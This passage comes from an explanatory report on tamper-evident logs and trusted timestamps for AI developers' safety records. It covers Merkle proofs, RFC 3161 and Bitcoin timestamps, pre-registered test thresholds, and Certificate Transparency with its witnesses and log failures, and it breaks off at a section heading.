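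The three-entry tree had a different shape, with entries 1 and 2 on its left branch and entry 3 on its right. The developer made its top hash, T(1–3), from T(1–2) and T(3). That top hash does not appear in the seven-entry tree, where entry 3 is paired with entry 4. The proof therefore has to include four hashes, T(3), T(4), T(1–2) and T(5–7), so that the regulator can build both top hashes.

- **The old tree head:** the regulator combines T(1–2) with T(3) and checks that the result is the top hash from 6 March.
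- **The new tree head:** the regulator combines T(3) with T(4) to get T(3–4), combines T(1–2) with that to get T(1–4), and combines that with T(5–7). The result should be the new top hash.

If an employee changed the test result in entry 2 after 6 March and rebuilt the whole tree, T(1–2) would change too. The developer can put only one value for T(1–2) in the proof, and neither the original value nor the altered one would reproduce both the old tree head and the new one. The regulator would therefore detect the change because it has kept the old tree head, whereas rebuilding a bare hash chain would have hidden it.

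The regulator can also detect a deletion from the end of the log. If the developer removes entry 7 and presents the other six, the count won't match the signed statement the regulator already has, which says there were seven.

Some consistency proofs are shorter. If the regulator's old tree head had covered four entries, its top hash would have been T(1–4), which is part of the new tree. The developer would then need to supply only T(5–7).

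### The size of the proofs

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree below the top, and doubling the log adds only one level. Each hash is 32 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof (at most) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

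A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than this, according to the limit Laurie and colleagues give. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built an RFC 6962 log for the actions of AI agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries.

The proofs in Crosby and Wallach's test were larger, at about 3,100 bytes each for a log of 80 million events. This is partly because each proof also traced a path to the newest entry, and partly because each hash came with 20 bytes of labels that made the log searchable.

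These labels have a use that RFC 6962 does not cover. A developer could flag every failed safety test when it logs the result. Each node in the tree also gets a flag if anything beneath it has one, and the hashes include the flags. When a reviewer asks for all the failures, the developer hands over every flagged entry and, for each branch without a flag, only the top hash. If the developer held back a flagged entry, the reviewer would see a flag on a branch that should have none.

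This shows that the developer has produced every flagged entry in the log. It cannot reveal a failure that someone logged without a flag or never logged.

The same labels let a log's operator delete old entries and prove that it deleted only the permitted ones. In a test on four million events from thirteen computers, Crosby and Wallach kept the events from one computer and deleted the other 98%, which removed about 95% of the tree. But the log can't produce proofs for a tree head once the operator has deleted its entries, so reviewers need to finish any checks that use those proofs before the deletion.

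### The cost of keeping the log

Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while their department's servers produced about ten. Signing took 83% of the processing time, and the rate rose to 10,500 events a second when other hardware did the signing. They estimated that signing one tree head for every 16 events would allow about 17,000 events a second. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes of disk space, nearly as much as the 14.0 gigabytes of events. This overhead would matter less for long entries such as test transcripts.

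Hashing now takes little time compared with running an AI model. Nakrani found that AuditWeave took about 22 microseconds to record an event, 93 times as long as adding it to an ordinary list (0.24 microseconds). A typical step in an AI system takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so recording it adds a fraction of one percent. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Making sure that an entry survives a crash takes much longer than hashing it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that logs whether each request to an AI system passed a policy check and returns a signed receipt. The prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it could leave the entries in temporary memory, but only about 240 when it had to wait for the disk to confirm each one. Building and signing a Merkle tree of 100,000 entries took less than a tenth of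 a second. For a developer that wants a complete record of a crashed training run, disk speed therefore matters more than the speed of the hash function.

Logging everything that happens inside a busy computer is harder, because a single program can generate a huge number of events. Forward-secure loggers must also act fast, because an intruder who gains control within moments could alter an event that is still waiting for its tag. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that computes each event's tag inside the core of the Linux operating system as the event occurs.

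Nitro also fixes a weakness in an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stored a readable tag beside every entry. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and present the last remaining tag as the current one. Nitro keeps a running tag that covers all the entries so far and encrypts any older copies it saves. An intruder can still delete entries but can't recover the older tag that would match the shortened log.

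Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro was 10 to 25 times faster than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times faster in more ordinary use. Its most important advantage may be that it loses fewer entries. In seven stress tests, Nitro dropped at most 2.2% of the log data, while QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system, dropped between 31% and 98% because it couldn't keep up.

The team also added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger with no protection against tampering. On its own, eAudit lost less than 5% of its data in every test, but the combination lost between 10% and 52%. Adding tamper-evidence to a logger not designed for it can therefore cause it to drop more entries, which are as unavailable to a reviewer as deleted ones.

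Nitro assumes that an intruder cannot read the computer's protected memory before breaking in. A company that owns the computer has had that access from the beginning, so Nitro protects against tampering by the company no better than Schneier and Kelsey's method does.

### Someone else must already hold an earlier hash

In all four of the 2026 prototypes, someone with enough control over the system could present an altered history that still passes verification. Ojewale and colleagues' checking program would accept a rebuilt chain, and Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute AuditWeave's entire chain. Zhang notes that a user with full control of the computer could stop the logging program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Beshane's prototype signs its tree heads, but the holder of the key could sign two conflicting histories or go back to an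 older copy of the log. Someone outside the operator's control has to hold an earlier hash to expose such changes, because better hashing would not solve the problem.

A tree head protects only the entries it covers. Once the regulator has the tree head from 6 March, the developer can't secretly change entries 1 to 3. It can still rewrite or remove entry 4 or any later entry until the regulator receives a tree head that covers it. The developer has at most a day to alter an entry unnoticed if it sends a tree head daily, and up to three months if it sends one quarterly.

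Someone also has to check the hash. Crosby and Wallach argue that if an operator knows nobody will ever check a particular tree head, the operator can safely falsify the entries that depend on it. Reviewers don't have to check every tree head. If they choose at random, they will almost certainly catch an operator that tampers regularly. But at least one reviewer must be honest, and the reviewers must compare what they have received, in case the operator has shown them different logs.

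The holder may also need to prove when the hash arrived, which is easier if an independent third party has dated it.

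## How can a developer prove when a record was made?

A trusted timestamp lets a developer prove a record's date to people who had no part in making the record. It is a third party's signed statement that a given hash existed at a given time. If a developer instead sends its tree head to a regulator on 6 March, the regulator knows when it arrived, but everyone else has to trust the regulator's account. Many records also have no regulator to receive them.

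### Linking each timestamp to its neighbours

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) compared the problem with dating entries in a scientist's laboratory notebook. The notebook's numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in a new entry, and a notary can stamp it regularly. Digital files have no such pages, but a client could deposit a copy of each file with a timestamping service. The service might read the file, lose it or record the wrong date. Sending only a hash keeps the contents private, and with a signed, dated reply, the service doesn't have to store anything. It is harder to stop a dishonest service from signing any date a client asks for.

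Haber and Stornetta's solution is to link the certificates that the service issues. Certificate number n has this form:

C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n))

L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))

Here t(n) is the time, id(n) is the client's number and y(n) is the hash the client sent. The link, L(n), repeats those three details from the previous certificate and adds a hash of that certificate's link. The service signs the certificate, C(n), and once the next request arrives, it tells the client who made that request.

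Suppose a developer's approval of a release is request 5,001 on 10 March, and a university makes request 5,002. The university's certificate then contains the hash of the approval. A reviewer who doubts the date can ask the university for its certificate, then ask the next client for theirs, and continue for as long as they like.

Suppose there was no approval in March, and in October the developer persuades the service to fake one. The university already holds a certificate containing the hash of whatever came before it, so the fake approval would need to have that same hash. The service can't postdate a document either, because next month's certificates have to include details of requests that nobody has made yet.

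The service could still prepare a whole chain of false certificates, long enough that even the most suspicious reviewer would give up checking it. Publishing the chain's latest hash somewhere that nobody can quietly change makes this much harder. The company Surety has used the linking idea since 1995 and has published its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). To substitute a false chain, Surety would also have to change the copies of the newspaper held in every library.

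Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The document's hash determines, in effect at random, which clients must sign the date. If a tenth of the clients are dishonest and twenty must sign, a forger would need to try about 10<sup>20</sup> hashes before finding one that selects only dishonest signers. However, enough clients must be available to sign whenever someone asks.

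### An RFC 3161 timestamp

The usual internet standard for timestamps is simpler and requires more trust. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, describes a single exchange between a client and a timestamping authority.

The client sends a hash and the name of the hash function, usually with a large random number that ties the reply to the request. The authority may check the hash's length but must not otherwise examine it. It returns a signed "token" containing the hash, the time, a serial number and a reference to the authority's policy. The token does not identify the client.

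A developer can send the top hash of a Merkle tree, so that one token dates every entry in its log. A reviewer who later receives a file and its token checks them as follows:

1. Hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the token.
2. Check the signature with the authority's public key.
3. Check that the authority's certificate reserves that key for timestamps, and whether the certificate has since lost its validity.
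4. Read the policy to find out how the authority keeps time and guards its key.

Tokens can also help establish the order of events. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second, their times show which came first only when they are more than two seconds apart, unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens.

### Stolen keys and dishonest authorities

A thief who steals an authority's key can sign tokens with any past date. Adams and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to distrust every token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. The authority may be able to identify the genuine tokens if it kept a full record of the tokens it issued. Otherwise a developer needs a second token from another authority, which the thief could not forge with the stolen key.

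Retiring a key is less damaging, because earlier tokens stay valid if the authority cancels its certificate and records an innocent reason, such as going out of business. If it leaves out the reason, reviewers must treat all the tokens as invalid, so a clerical omission could invalidate years of a developer's evidence.

RFC 3161 offers little protection against an authority that colludes with its client. The standard does not require authorities to link their tokens, so a backdated token need not conflict with any that other clients hold. It also allows an organisation to run an authority for its own use. A developer could truthfully describe its records as "timestamped under RFC 3161" even if its own server had signed every token, so the reviewer should first find out who runs the authority. Using two independent authorities makes collusion harder, because the developer would have to corrupt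 both.

### Qualified timestamps in EU law

The EU uses supervision to guard against dishonest and careless timestamp authorities. Under its eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic signatures and similar services, only supervised providers can issue "qualified" timestamps. Article 41, in the current text on EUR-Lex, has courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the right date and time and that the data has not changed since. Someone who disputes the date therefore has to produce evidence against it. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but an ordinary timestamp carries no such presumption. UK law has kept the same rule in *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*.

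*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets technical standards that providers can follow to show they qualify. Providers that follow them must support RFC 3161, keep their signing keys in certified hardware, scan for vulnerabilities every quarter and commission a simulated attack every year. These rules make theft and carelessness less likely, but a provider that passed every inspection could still sign a false date.

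The presumption doesn't extend to whether a timestamped test result was correct.

### Renewing old timestamps

Signature methods and hash functions weaken over time, and a timestamp may need to outlast both. Haber and Stornetta propose timestamping the old timestamp with a newer method before the old method breaks.

For example, a developer timestamps an approval in 2026 and learns in 2033 that the token's signature method will soon be unsafe. The developer gets a new token, made with a stronger method, that covers both the approval and the old token. A reviewer in 2040 can see that the old token existed in 2033, when nobody could forge it, and can still trust its 2026 date. The new token has to cover the approval itself because the old token identifies the approval only by its hash, and the old hash function could also fail.

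The developer also has to keep evidence that the first authority's certificate was valid at the time. If the developer renews a genuine token too late, a reviewer can't tell it from a forgery. Companies can pay a qualified archiving service, which eIDAS also recognises, to manage this. These services must keep records legible and intact after the original technology becomes obsolete.

Linked timestamps are less exposed to broken signatures because the links between certificates depend only on hashes, but they still need to be renewed before the hash function fails.

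### Anchoring a hash in Bitcoin

A developer can also avoid trusting one authority by putting the hash in a public blockchain. Bitcoin's ledger is a hash chain of blocks, each containing a batch of transactions and an approximate time. Computers around the world hold copies of it. Adding a block takes a great deal of computation, and anyone rewriting an old block would have to redo that work for every block since.

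OpenTimestamps, a free system led by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, makes this cheap by combining many timestamps. Its servers gather submitted hashes into Merkle trees and put a single top hash into a Bitcoin transaction. Each file's proof lists the hashing steps that lead from the file to a block header. Todd used the system to timestamp 750 million files from the Internet Archive, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*.

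A server can't produce a false proof, but it can go offline. The developer should download the complete proof once it is ready, because a reviewer with an incomplete proof needs the server to supply the missing steps.

| | Authority using RFC 3161 | Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the reviewer must trust | The authority and its protection of the key | No single party, but the Bitcoin network as a whole |
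| Precision | Often one second or better | Usually within two or three hours |
| Wait for a full proof | Usually seconds | Usually hours |
| Cost | Depends on the authority | Free through the public servers |
| Presumption in EU courts | Yes, if qualified | No |

The precision figures come from Pinkas, Pope and Ross (2003), in *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)*, and from Todd. Todd adds that a block's time is almost certainly right to within a day. Cost is rarely a reason to choose one method over the other, since a developer can cover a whole day's records with one token.

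Bitcoin's lack of an owner is also why it has no special status in EU law. The eIDAS regulation now presumes that entries in "qualified electronic ledgers" are intact and in the right order. To qualify, a ledger must be created and managed by qualified providers, according to Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024), and no such provider runs Bitcoin.

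In practice, people who check Bitcoin proofs often trust an intermediary anyway. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), a draft specification by the operator of two anchoring services, requires reviewers to check block headers against a copy of the chain that they have validated themselves. It also recommends waiting for six blocks, counting the one with the hash, in case the network discards a recent block. Fassbender acknowledges that neither service yet waits for six blocks, and that the services' published checking program gets its headers from a single website. A reviewer who uses that program has to trust the website much as they would trust an authority.

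The two methods work well together, and Fassbender's draft allows for both. A developer could get a qualified timestamp for its most important tree heads, for precision and legal weight, and a Bitcoin proof in case the timestamping authority turns out to be dishonest.

### Proving "no later than" and "no earlier than"

A timestamp of 3 March shows that a file existed on 3 March, but the file could be years older. This is still enough to expose backdating, because someone who writes a test result on 20 March and dates it 3 March can't get a genuine timestamp from before 20 March.

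Routine timestamping also protects records that nobody yet has a reason to falsify. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that handles many documents a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company timestamps every document, it will be too late to alter those few by the time anyone knows which they are. Similarly, an AI developer may not know which records are incriminating until after an accident. Todd gives the example of a break-in. If investigators know when it began, earlier timestamps show which records the intruder can't have changed.

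A timestamp alone can't prove that a file is no older than it appears. Suppose a developer tested an early version of its model in January and wants to pass off the transcript as a March test of the final version. The developer can change the date in the file, timestamp it on 3 March and get a valid token.

To rule out an earlier date, the developer has to include in the file a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of a Bitcoin block from that morning. If the developer then timestamps the file in the afternoon, it must have finished the file between the block's creation and the timestamp.

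A block hash included in a file helps date the finished file, but not the text inside it. For example, a developer could paste a transcript from January under a block hash from March. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly notes that a blockchain record of where training data came from does not prove what the training set contained.

Haber and Stornetta suggested making the timestamp part of the event itself. For example, a telephone exchange could require information from the previous call before it connected the next one. In an AI test, that morning's block hash could determine which 200 requests the model receives from a pool of 100,000. The developer could not have known in advance which 200 to use, so an old transcript would almost certainly contain the wrong ones. This would not stop a developer that had already run the whole pool or one that made up the answers.

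### A threshold set before the test

Timestamps are especially useful for commitments made before a result is known. Suppose a developer plans to give its next model 100 hacking tasks and promises to add safeguards if the model completes too many. If the developer sets the limit after seeing the score, it can always set one above that score.

On 1 May, the developer writes a document stating that 35 or more completed tasks will trigger the safeguards. The document also identifies the model, the tasks, the scoring rules and the budget. The developer adds a long random number, hashes the document and gets a timestamp token for the hash from an authority. On 4 May, the model completes 33 tasks. The developer then publishes the score, the document and the token, and anyone can check that the limit of 35 existed by 1 May.

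Timestamping a plan helps only if the timestamp clearly comes before the results. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, planned each step of a study in advance and anchored each plan's hash in Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps. For three steps, the Bitcoin block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so Gracia's own logs are the only evidence that the plans came first. A timestamp token from a timestamping authority, requested before each step began, would have avoided the problem.

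Timestamping a plan also doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. When one of Gracia's search rules failed its first check, Gracia changed the rule without timestamping the new version. Readers know about both problems because the paper lists them.

### Twenty thresholds in a drawer

The developer with the hacking test can also cheat without forging anything. On 1 May it writes twenty documents that are identical except for their limits and random numbers. The first sets the limit at 5 tasks, the second at 10, and so on up to 100. It gets a separate timestamp for each and keeps them all private.

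When the model completes 33 tasks, the developer publishes the document with the limit of 35 and says that the model stayed below it. The developer keeps private the six documents with limits from 5 to 30, all of which would have required safeguards. Every check on the published document succeeds because the document did exist on 1 May.

Todd describes the same trick with two conflicting chat logs. Someone timestamps both in advance and later reveals the more convenient one. Otherwise useful privacy features help conceal the trick. The random numbers hide what the other hashes stand for, and RFC 3161 tokens don't name the client. According to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, its public servers don't require an account, so nothing there connects the twenty requests either.

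The remedy is to make the number of commitments public while keeping their contents private. Before the test, the developer sends the hash of its document to a public register, which publishes it with the developer's name, the model, the test, the date and a sequence number. A reviewer who finds twenty registrations for one test can then demand to see all twenty documents. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason.

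For this to work, reviewers have to ignore any commitment that the developer didn't register, however good its timestamp. They also need a rule for registered documents that the developer won't reveal, such as assuming that each contained a limit the model exceeded. A developer can correct a mistake by making a new registration that refers to the old one and explaining the change. The register should also verify names, or the developer could spread its twenty thresholds among subsidiaries.

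Registration does not stop the developer from running the test privately beforehand, without recording it, and choosing a limit to suit the result. An outside evaluator could prevent this for a particular set of tasks by withholding them until the developer has registered its limit.

The register's operator also has to be honest, because it could show one reviewer a list with a single threshold and another a list with twenty.

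## How do public transparency logs keep the log's operator honest?

A register's operator can hide nineteen of a developer's twenty thresholds from some readers only if those readers never compare their list with the full one. Public transparency logs make this deception hard to keep up, because anyone can read them and outsiders can check that they have all received the same version. The largest example is Certificate Transparency, the system of certificate logs that RFC 6962 was written for.

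### False certificates and the DigiNotar case

A browser connecting to a bank's website must verify that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular web address. A certificate authority signs it after checking who controls the address. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any address, so a bank that chooses a careful authority is still exposed to another authority's mistakes.

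In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them covered Google's websites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in within weeks and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google certificate and did not warn the public. That certificate was discovered in late August, seven weeks after the intruder made it, when an Iranian user reported a browser warning. The warning appeared only because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, a protection that most websites lacked. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

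The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, found that DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and that someone had tampered with them. The intruder could therefore have issued further certificates that did not appear in the logs.

Google could not have objected sooner, because DigiNotar did not have to show anyone what it signed. McPherrin notes in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, an article for the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, that before Certificate Transparency, a malicious certificate that affected relatively few people might never attract wider attention. Certificate Transparency gives the real owner of an address a place to find false certificates for it, though it doesn't prevent an authority from signing them.

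### From submission to refusal

A certificate passes through the system in this order:

1. **Submission.** The authority sends a log a "precertificate", which contains the same information as the planned certificate but which browsers will not accept.
2. **Promise.** The log's operator returns a signed promise to add the entry, known as a signed certificate timestamp or SCT. The authority usually puts the promises it collects inside the final certificate.
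3. **Maximum delay.** In the original design, the operator then has a fixed period, conventionally 24 hours, to add the entry to its Merkle tree. This lets authorities issue certificates without waiting for the tree.
4. **Tree head.** The operator periodically signs and publishes a new tree head that covers the added entries.
5. **Monitoring.** Monitors download every entry, recompute the top hash and compare it with the tree head. Many also alert website owners to new certificates for their addresses.
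6. **Auditing.** Auditors take the promises they come across and check that the operator kept them, for example by asking for an inclusion proof.
7. **Refusal.** When someone visits the website, the browser checks the promises and rejects the certificate if it has too few.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate with embedded promises from logs to record it to have them from at least two logs if it lasts up to 180 days, and from at least three if it lasts longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators, and at least one must still be in good standing when the browser checks. Without these promises, a website's visitors would see an error page, so certificate authorities have a strong commercial reason to obtain them.

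Chrome checks the signature on an operator's promise to log a certificate, but the signature doesn't prove that the operator kept the promise. An operator working with an intruder could sign the promise and then leave the certificate out of the log. Chrome would still require a promise from at least one other operator, which would have to either break its promise too or log the certificate where monitors could see it. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy* describes another check, auditing that looks in the logs for certificates people have encountered on the internet, which may expose the broken promise if the certificate is used in an attack.

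A copy of Chrome stops requiring the promises if it goes 70 days without a fresh list of accepted logs. Without this limit, an old browser might one day reject every website because it would not recognise any of the logs in use.

### Chrome's rule of June 2026

For years, Chrome rejected unlogged certificates, but its rules did not forbid certificate authorities from issuing them. DigiCert, a large authority, let its customers opt out of logging until 1 June 2026, according to its *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*.

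Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires the certificate authorities that Chrome trusts to put every precertificate in at least one recognised log before they issue the matching certificate. The requirement took effect on 15 June 2026. Until then the policy had only recommended logging, within 24 hours. An authority that breaks the rule risks removal from Chrome's list, which would make all its certificates useless in the browser.

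Logging the final certificate is still only a recommendation. Read literally, the new duty also applies only where a precertificate exists, so an authority that never created one would not violate it. The main protection against an unlogged certificate is therefore still the browser's refusal to accept it.

### When nobody reads the log

Publishing a false certificate in a log helps only if someone notices it. Ristić (2025) reports in *Waiting for Static CT Logs* that between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address used by the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitor, but it later acknowledged that it had missed the certificates in the public logs because its alerts did not cover them properly.

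Website owners are well placed to do this checking because they know which certificates they asked for. A bank, for example, can recognise a false certificate for its site without understanding anything else in the log. Most owners have a monitoring service download the log and send them only the entries that mention their addresses.

### How a split view survives consistency proofs

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and its operator has agreed to help an intruder with a false certificate for a bank. The operator makes two versions of the log that differ at entry 1,001. Version A contains the false certificate there, and version B contains an ordinary certificate for someone else. The operator adds the same later entries to both.

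An auditor who receives version A gets a valid inclusion proof for the false certificate. The bank's monitor receives version B, where the false certificate does not appear. When the log reaches 2,000 entries, both ask for a consistency proof, and both proofs are valid:

- **The auditor's proof** shows that version A at 2,000 entries extends version A at 1,001.
- **The monitor's proof** shows that version B at 2,000 entries extends version B at 1,001.

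Neither version ever changed an old entry, so the proofs are correct. A consistency proof only connects the two tree heads it is given, and the operator makes sure that nobody holds one from each version. If the auditor and monitor compared their tree heads at 1,001 entries, they would see two different top hashes, both signed by the operator. The operator could not explain this away. It also could not merge the versions afterwards, so it would have to keep the two groups from comparing tree heads for as long as the log was in use.

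One solution is gossip, in which browsers, monitors and websites pass on the tree heads they have seen. This needs no central body, but it works only if enough people take part that someone eventually compares tree heads from the two versions. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, calls it a fundamental challenge to balance this need for broad participation against reliance on external auditors. Gossip can also compromise privacy, because details of the certificates a browser has seen can reveal which websites its user visits.

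### Witnesses

Witnesses make the comparison before anyone relies on a tree head. A witness is an independent party that keeps the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new tree head, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old one to the new one and countersigns only if the proof is valid. A witness that is honest and has not been hacked will therefore never sign both version A and version B.

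A reader of the log then ignores any tree head without enough countersignatures. In the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers check for a quorum, a required number of witnesses, before they trust an inclusion proof. Readers don't have to contact the witnesses, since the signatures arrive with the tree head. But they need to rely on many of the same witnesses as the monitors. If the two groups used entirely different witnesses, the operator could show one version of the log to one set of witnesses and a different version to the other.

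A single witness can establish that the operator only adds entries to the version of the log that the witness has seen. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, explains that it takes several witnesses to show that everyone sees the same version. Witnesses never judge the entries, so they would countersign a log full of false certificates, and the same witness can serve very different kinds of log.

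### How many witnesses must collude

Niels Möller worked out the arithmetic on the mailing list of Sigsum, a log for digital signatures. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. To maintain two versions, a dishonest operator needs k signatures on each, or 2k in total. Every honest witness will sign one version, and every dishonest witness will sign both. With d dishonest witnesses, the operator can therefore collect at most (n − d) + 2d signatures, which equals n + d. The split succeeds only if n + d is at least 2k, so the operator needs at least this many dishonest witnesses:

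d = 2k − n

With 15 witnesses and a required majority of 8, an operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting versions of the log signed. The operator shows version A to seven honest witnesses and version B to the other seven, and the dishonest one signs both, so each version has eight valid signatures.

| Signatures required from 15 witnesses | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline before the log stops |
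|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 13 | 11 | 2 |

A higher quorum makes collusion harder, but it also means that fewer absent witnesses are enough to block the log. Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, so Möller looked for a quorum at which the same number of dishonest witnesses could neither block the log nor split it, and arrived at a little over two-thirds of the witnesses. With 15 witnesses, readers should require 11 signatures, so that no four dishonest witnesses can do either. Tolerating even one dishonest witness requires at least four witnesses in total.

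These numbers assume that witnesses fail independently. Different custodians around the world hold the 15 devices of the ArmoredWitness network, but transparency.dev acknowledges that all of them depend on the reputation of Google's TrustFabric team. Möller makes a similar point in defence of the simple majority. The easiest way to attack the devices may be through a software update, and a bad update could compromise all 15 as easily as one. Three witnesses run by a regulator, a university and a rival company could give a reviewer more assurance than 15 identical devices.

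Chrome's policy for certificate logs relies on multiple operators, public monitoring and the threat of removing a log. It does not require countersignatures, though witnesses already provide them for other logs, including ones for software packages and firmware.

### A log that failed because of one wrong bit

The removal of DigiCert's Yeti2022 log shows how strict the checks are. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitor Cert Spotter, describes it in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). On 30 June 2021 Cert Spotter downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries, computed the top hash and found that it did not match the tree head. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, then tried flipping each bit of that entry's correct hash and found one change that matched the tree. A single bit had flipped before the operator signed the tree head, probably because of a hardware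 fault or a cosmic ray.

The operator couldn't repair the log. To make the published tree head correct, it would have needed to find an entry that produced the damaged hash, which is computationally infeasible. It also couldn't issue a corrected tree head for the same number of entries, because that would have contradicted the one it had already signed.

Chrome retired the log from 21 July, although O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, stressed that there was no evidence of any fault by DigiCert. Promises made before that date and included in a certificate still counted towards the required number if the certificate also had a promise from a log that Chrome had not retired. Existing certificates that had originally complied with the policy met that condition, so websites kept working. Authorities had to use other logs for new certificates.

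Browser makers can be strict with logs because no website depends on a single one. After a similar fault, an AI developer that kept its records in only one log would have to either abandon years of evidence or ask reviewers to accept an exception that a dishonest developer would also want.

### Twenty-three failures

Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 ended a log's use.

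| What happened | Failures | Ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| The operator broke a promise to add an entry | 6 | 6 |
| The operator missed the maximum delay | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| Data loss, a wrong entry or a stolen key | 3 | 3 |

Ayer attributes none of these incidents to an operator that meant to deceive anyone, though the causes of four are unknown. The inconsistent tree heads came from ordinary mistakes. In 2016 an operator reused a real log's key for a test log, in 2017 another botched a database recovery, and in 2020 a third connected a test log to live systems, which ruined two logs. Conflicting tree heads look the same to an outsider whether a mistake or fraud caused them. The record therefore shows that outsiders can catch inconsistencies, but it is weak evidence of how well the system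 would handle an operator that carefully kept its victims and monitors from comparing what they saw.

The most common causes were technical. Many operators accepted certificates faster than they could add them to the tree, and some then left out entries they had promised to include. Others struggled with large databases. DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log lost entries after its database became overloaded in March 2025, and *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) recommended that browsers retire the log.

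### The move to static logs

In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed a simpler way to run these logs. A traditional server looks up each reader's request in a database, while a "static" log publishes its contents as ordinary files called tiles, each containing up to 256 entries or hashes. A full tile never changes, so operators can keep it in cheap storage and serve copies from anywhere. Both designs use the same Merkle tree structure.

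A static log also removes the maximum delay. The operator returns the promise only after the entry is in the tree. This makes issuing a certificate slightly slower, but the operator can no longer accept an entry and forget to add it.

| | RFC 6962 servers | Static logs |
|---|---|---|
| How readers get entries | The server answers each request from a database | Readers download fixed files |
| When the operator signs its promise | Often before the entry is in the tree | After the entry is in the tree |
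| Finding an entry | By its hash or position | By its position |
| Reported yearly cost | "Approaching seven figures" for all of Let's Encrypt's logs | About $10,000 for Valsorda's log |

The cost of the older logs comes from *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). Let's Encrypt split its logs into six-month pieces, but each piece still took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the database. For static logs, Valsorda estimated the cost of a log that runs on one server. The two amounts cover different numbers of logs and different amounts of traffic, so they don't show that costs fell a hundredfold. McPherrin expected Let's Encrypt's static logs to cost more than Valsorda's but far less than its old ones.

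*Introducing TesseraCT*, from transparency.dev, describes a program for static logs that needs one server where its predecessor needed three. The program handled up to 1,700 certificates a second in a cloud test and 10,000 on a local machine, while existing logs receive roughly 300. An AI developer's log of approvals and test results would be far smaller than these certificate logs.

Chrome began to accept static logs in early 2025 but still required each certificate to have a promise from at least one older RFC 6962 log. This protected against failures in the new software and gave monitors time to adapt. In November, a message on behalf of Chrome's team, *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025), proposed dropping this requirement, and Chrome's current policy no longer contains it. Let's Encrypt stopped adding entries to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and planned to shut them down at the end of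 February 2026.

Static logs have had failures too. A software bug put wrong data into two entries of a log run by the small operator IPng, which retired the log in September 2025. That summer, a bug in Cloudflare's static logs left some files missing. An outside monitor reported the problem, and Valenta (2025) admitted in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that Cloudflare's own monitor had recorded it without raising an alert.

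### A monitor that refused to follow

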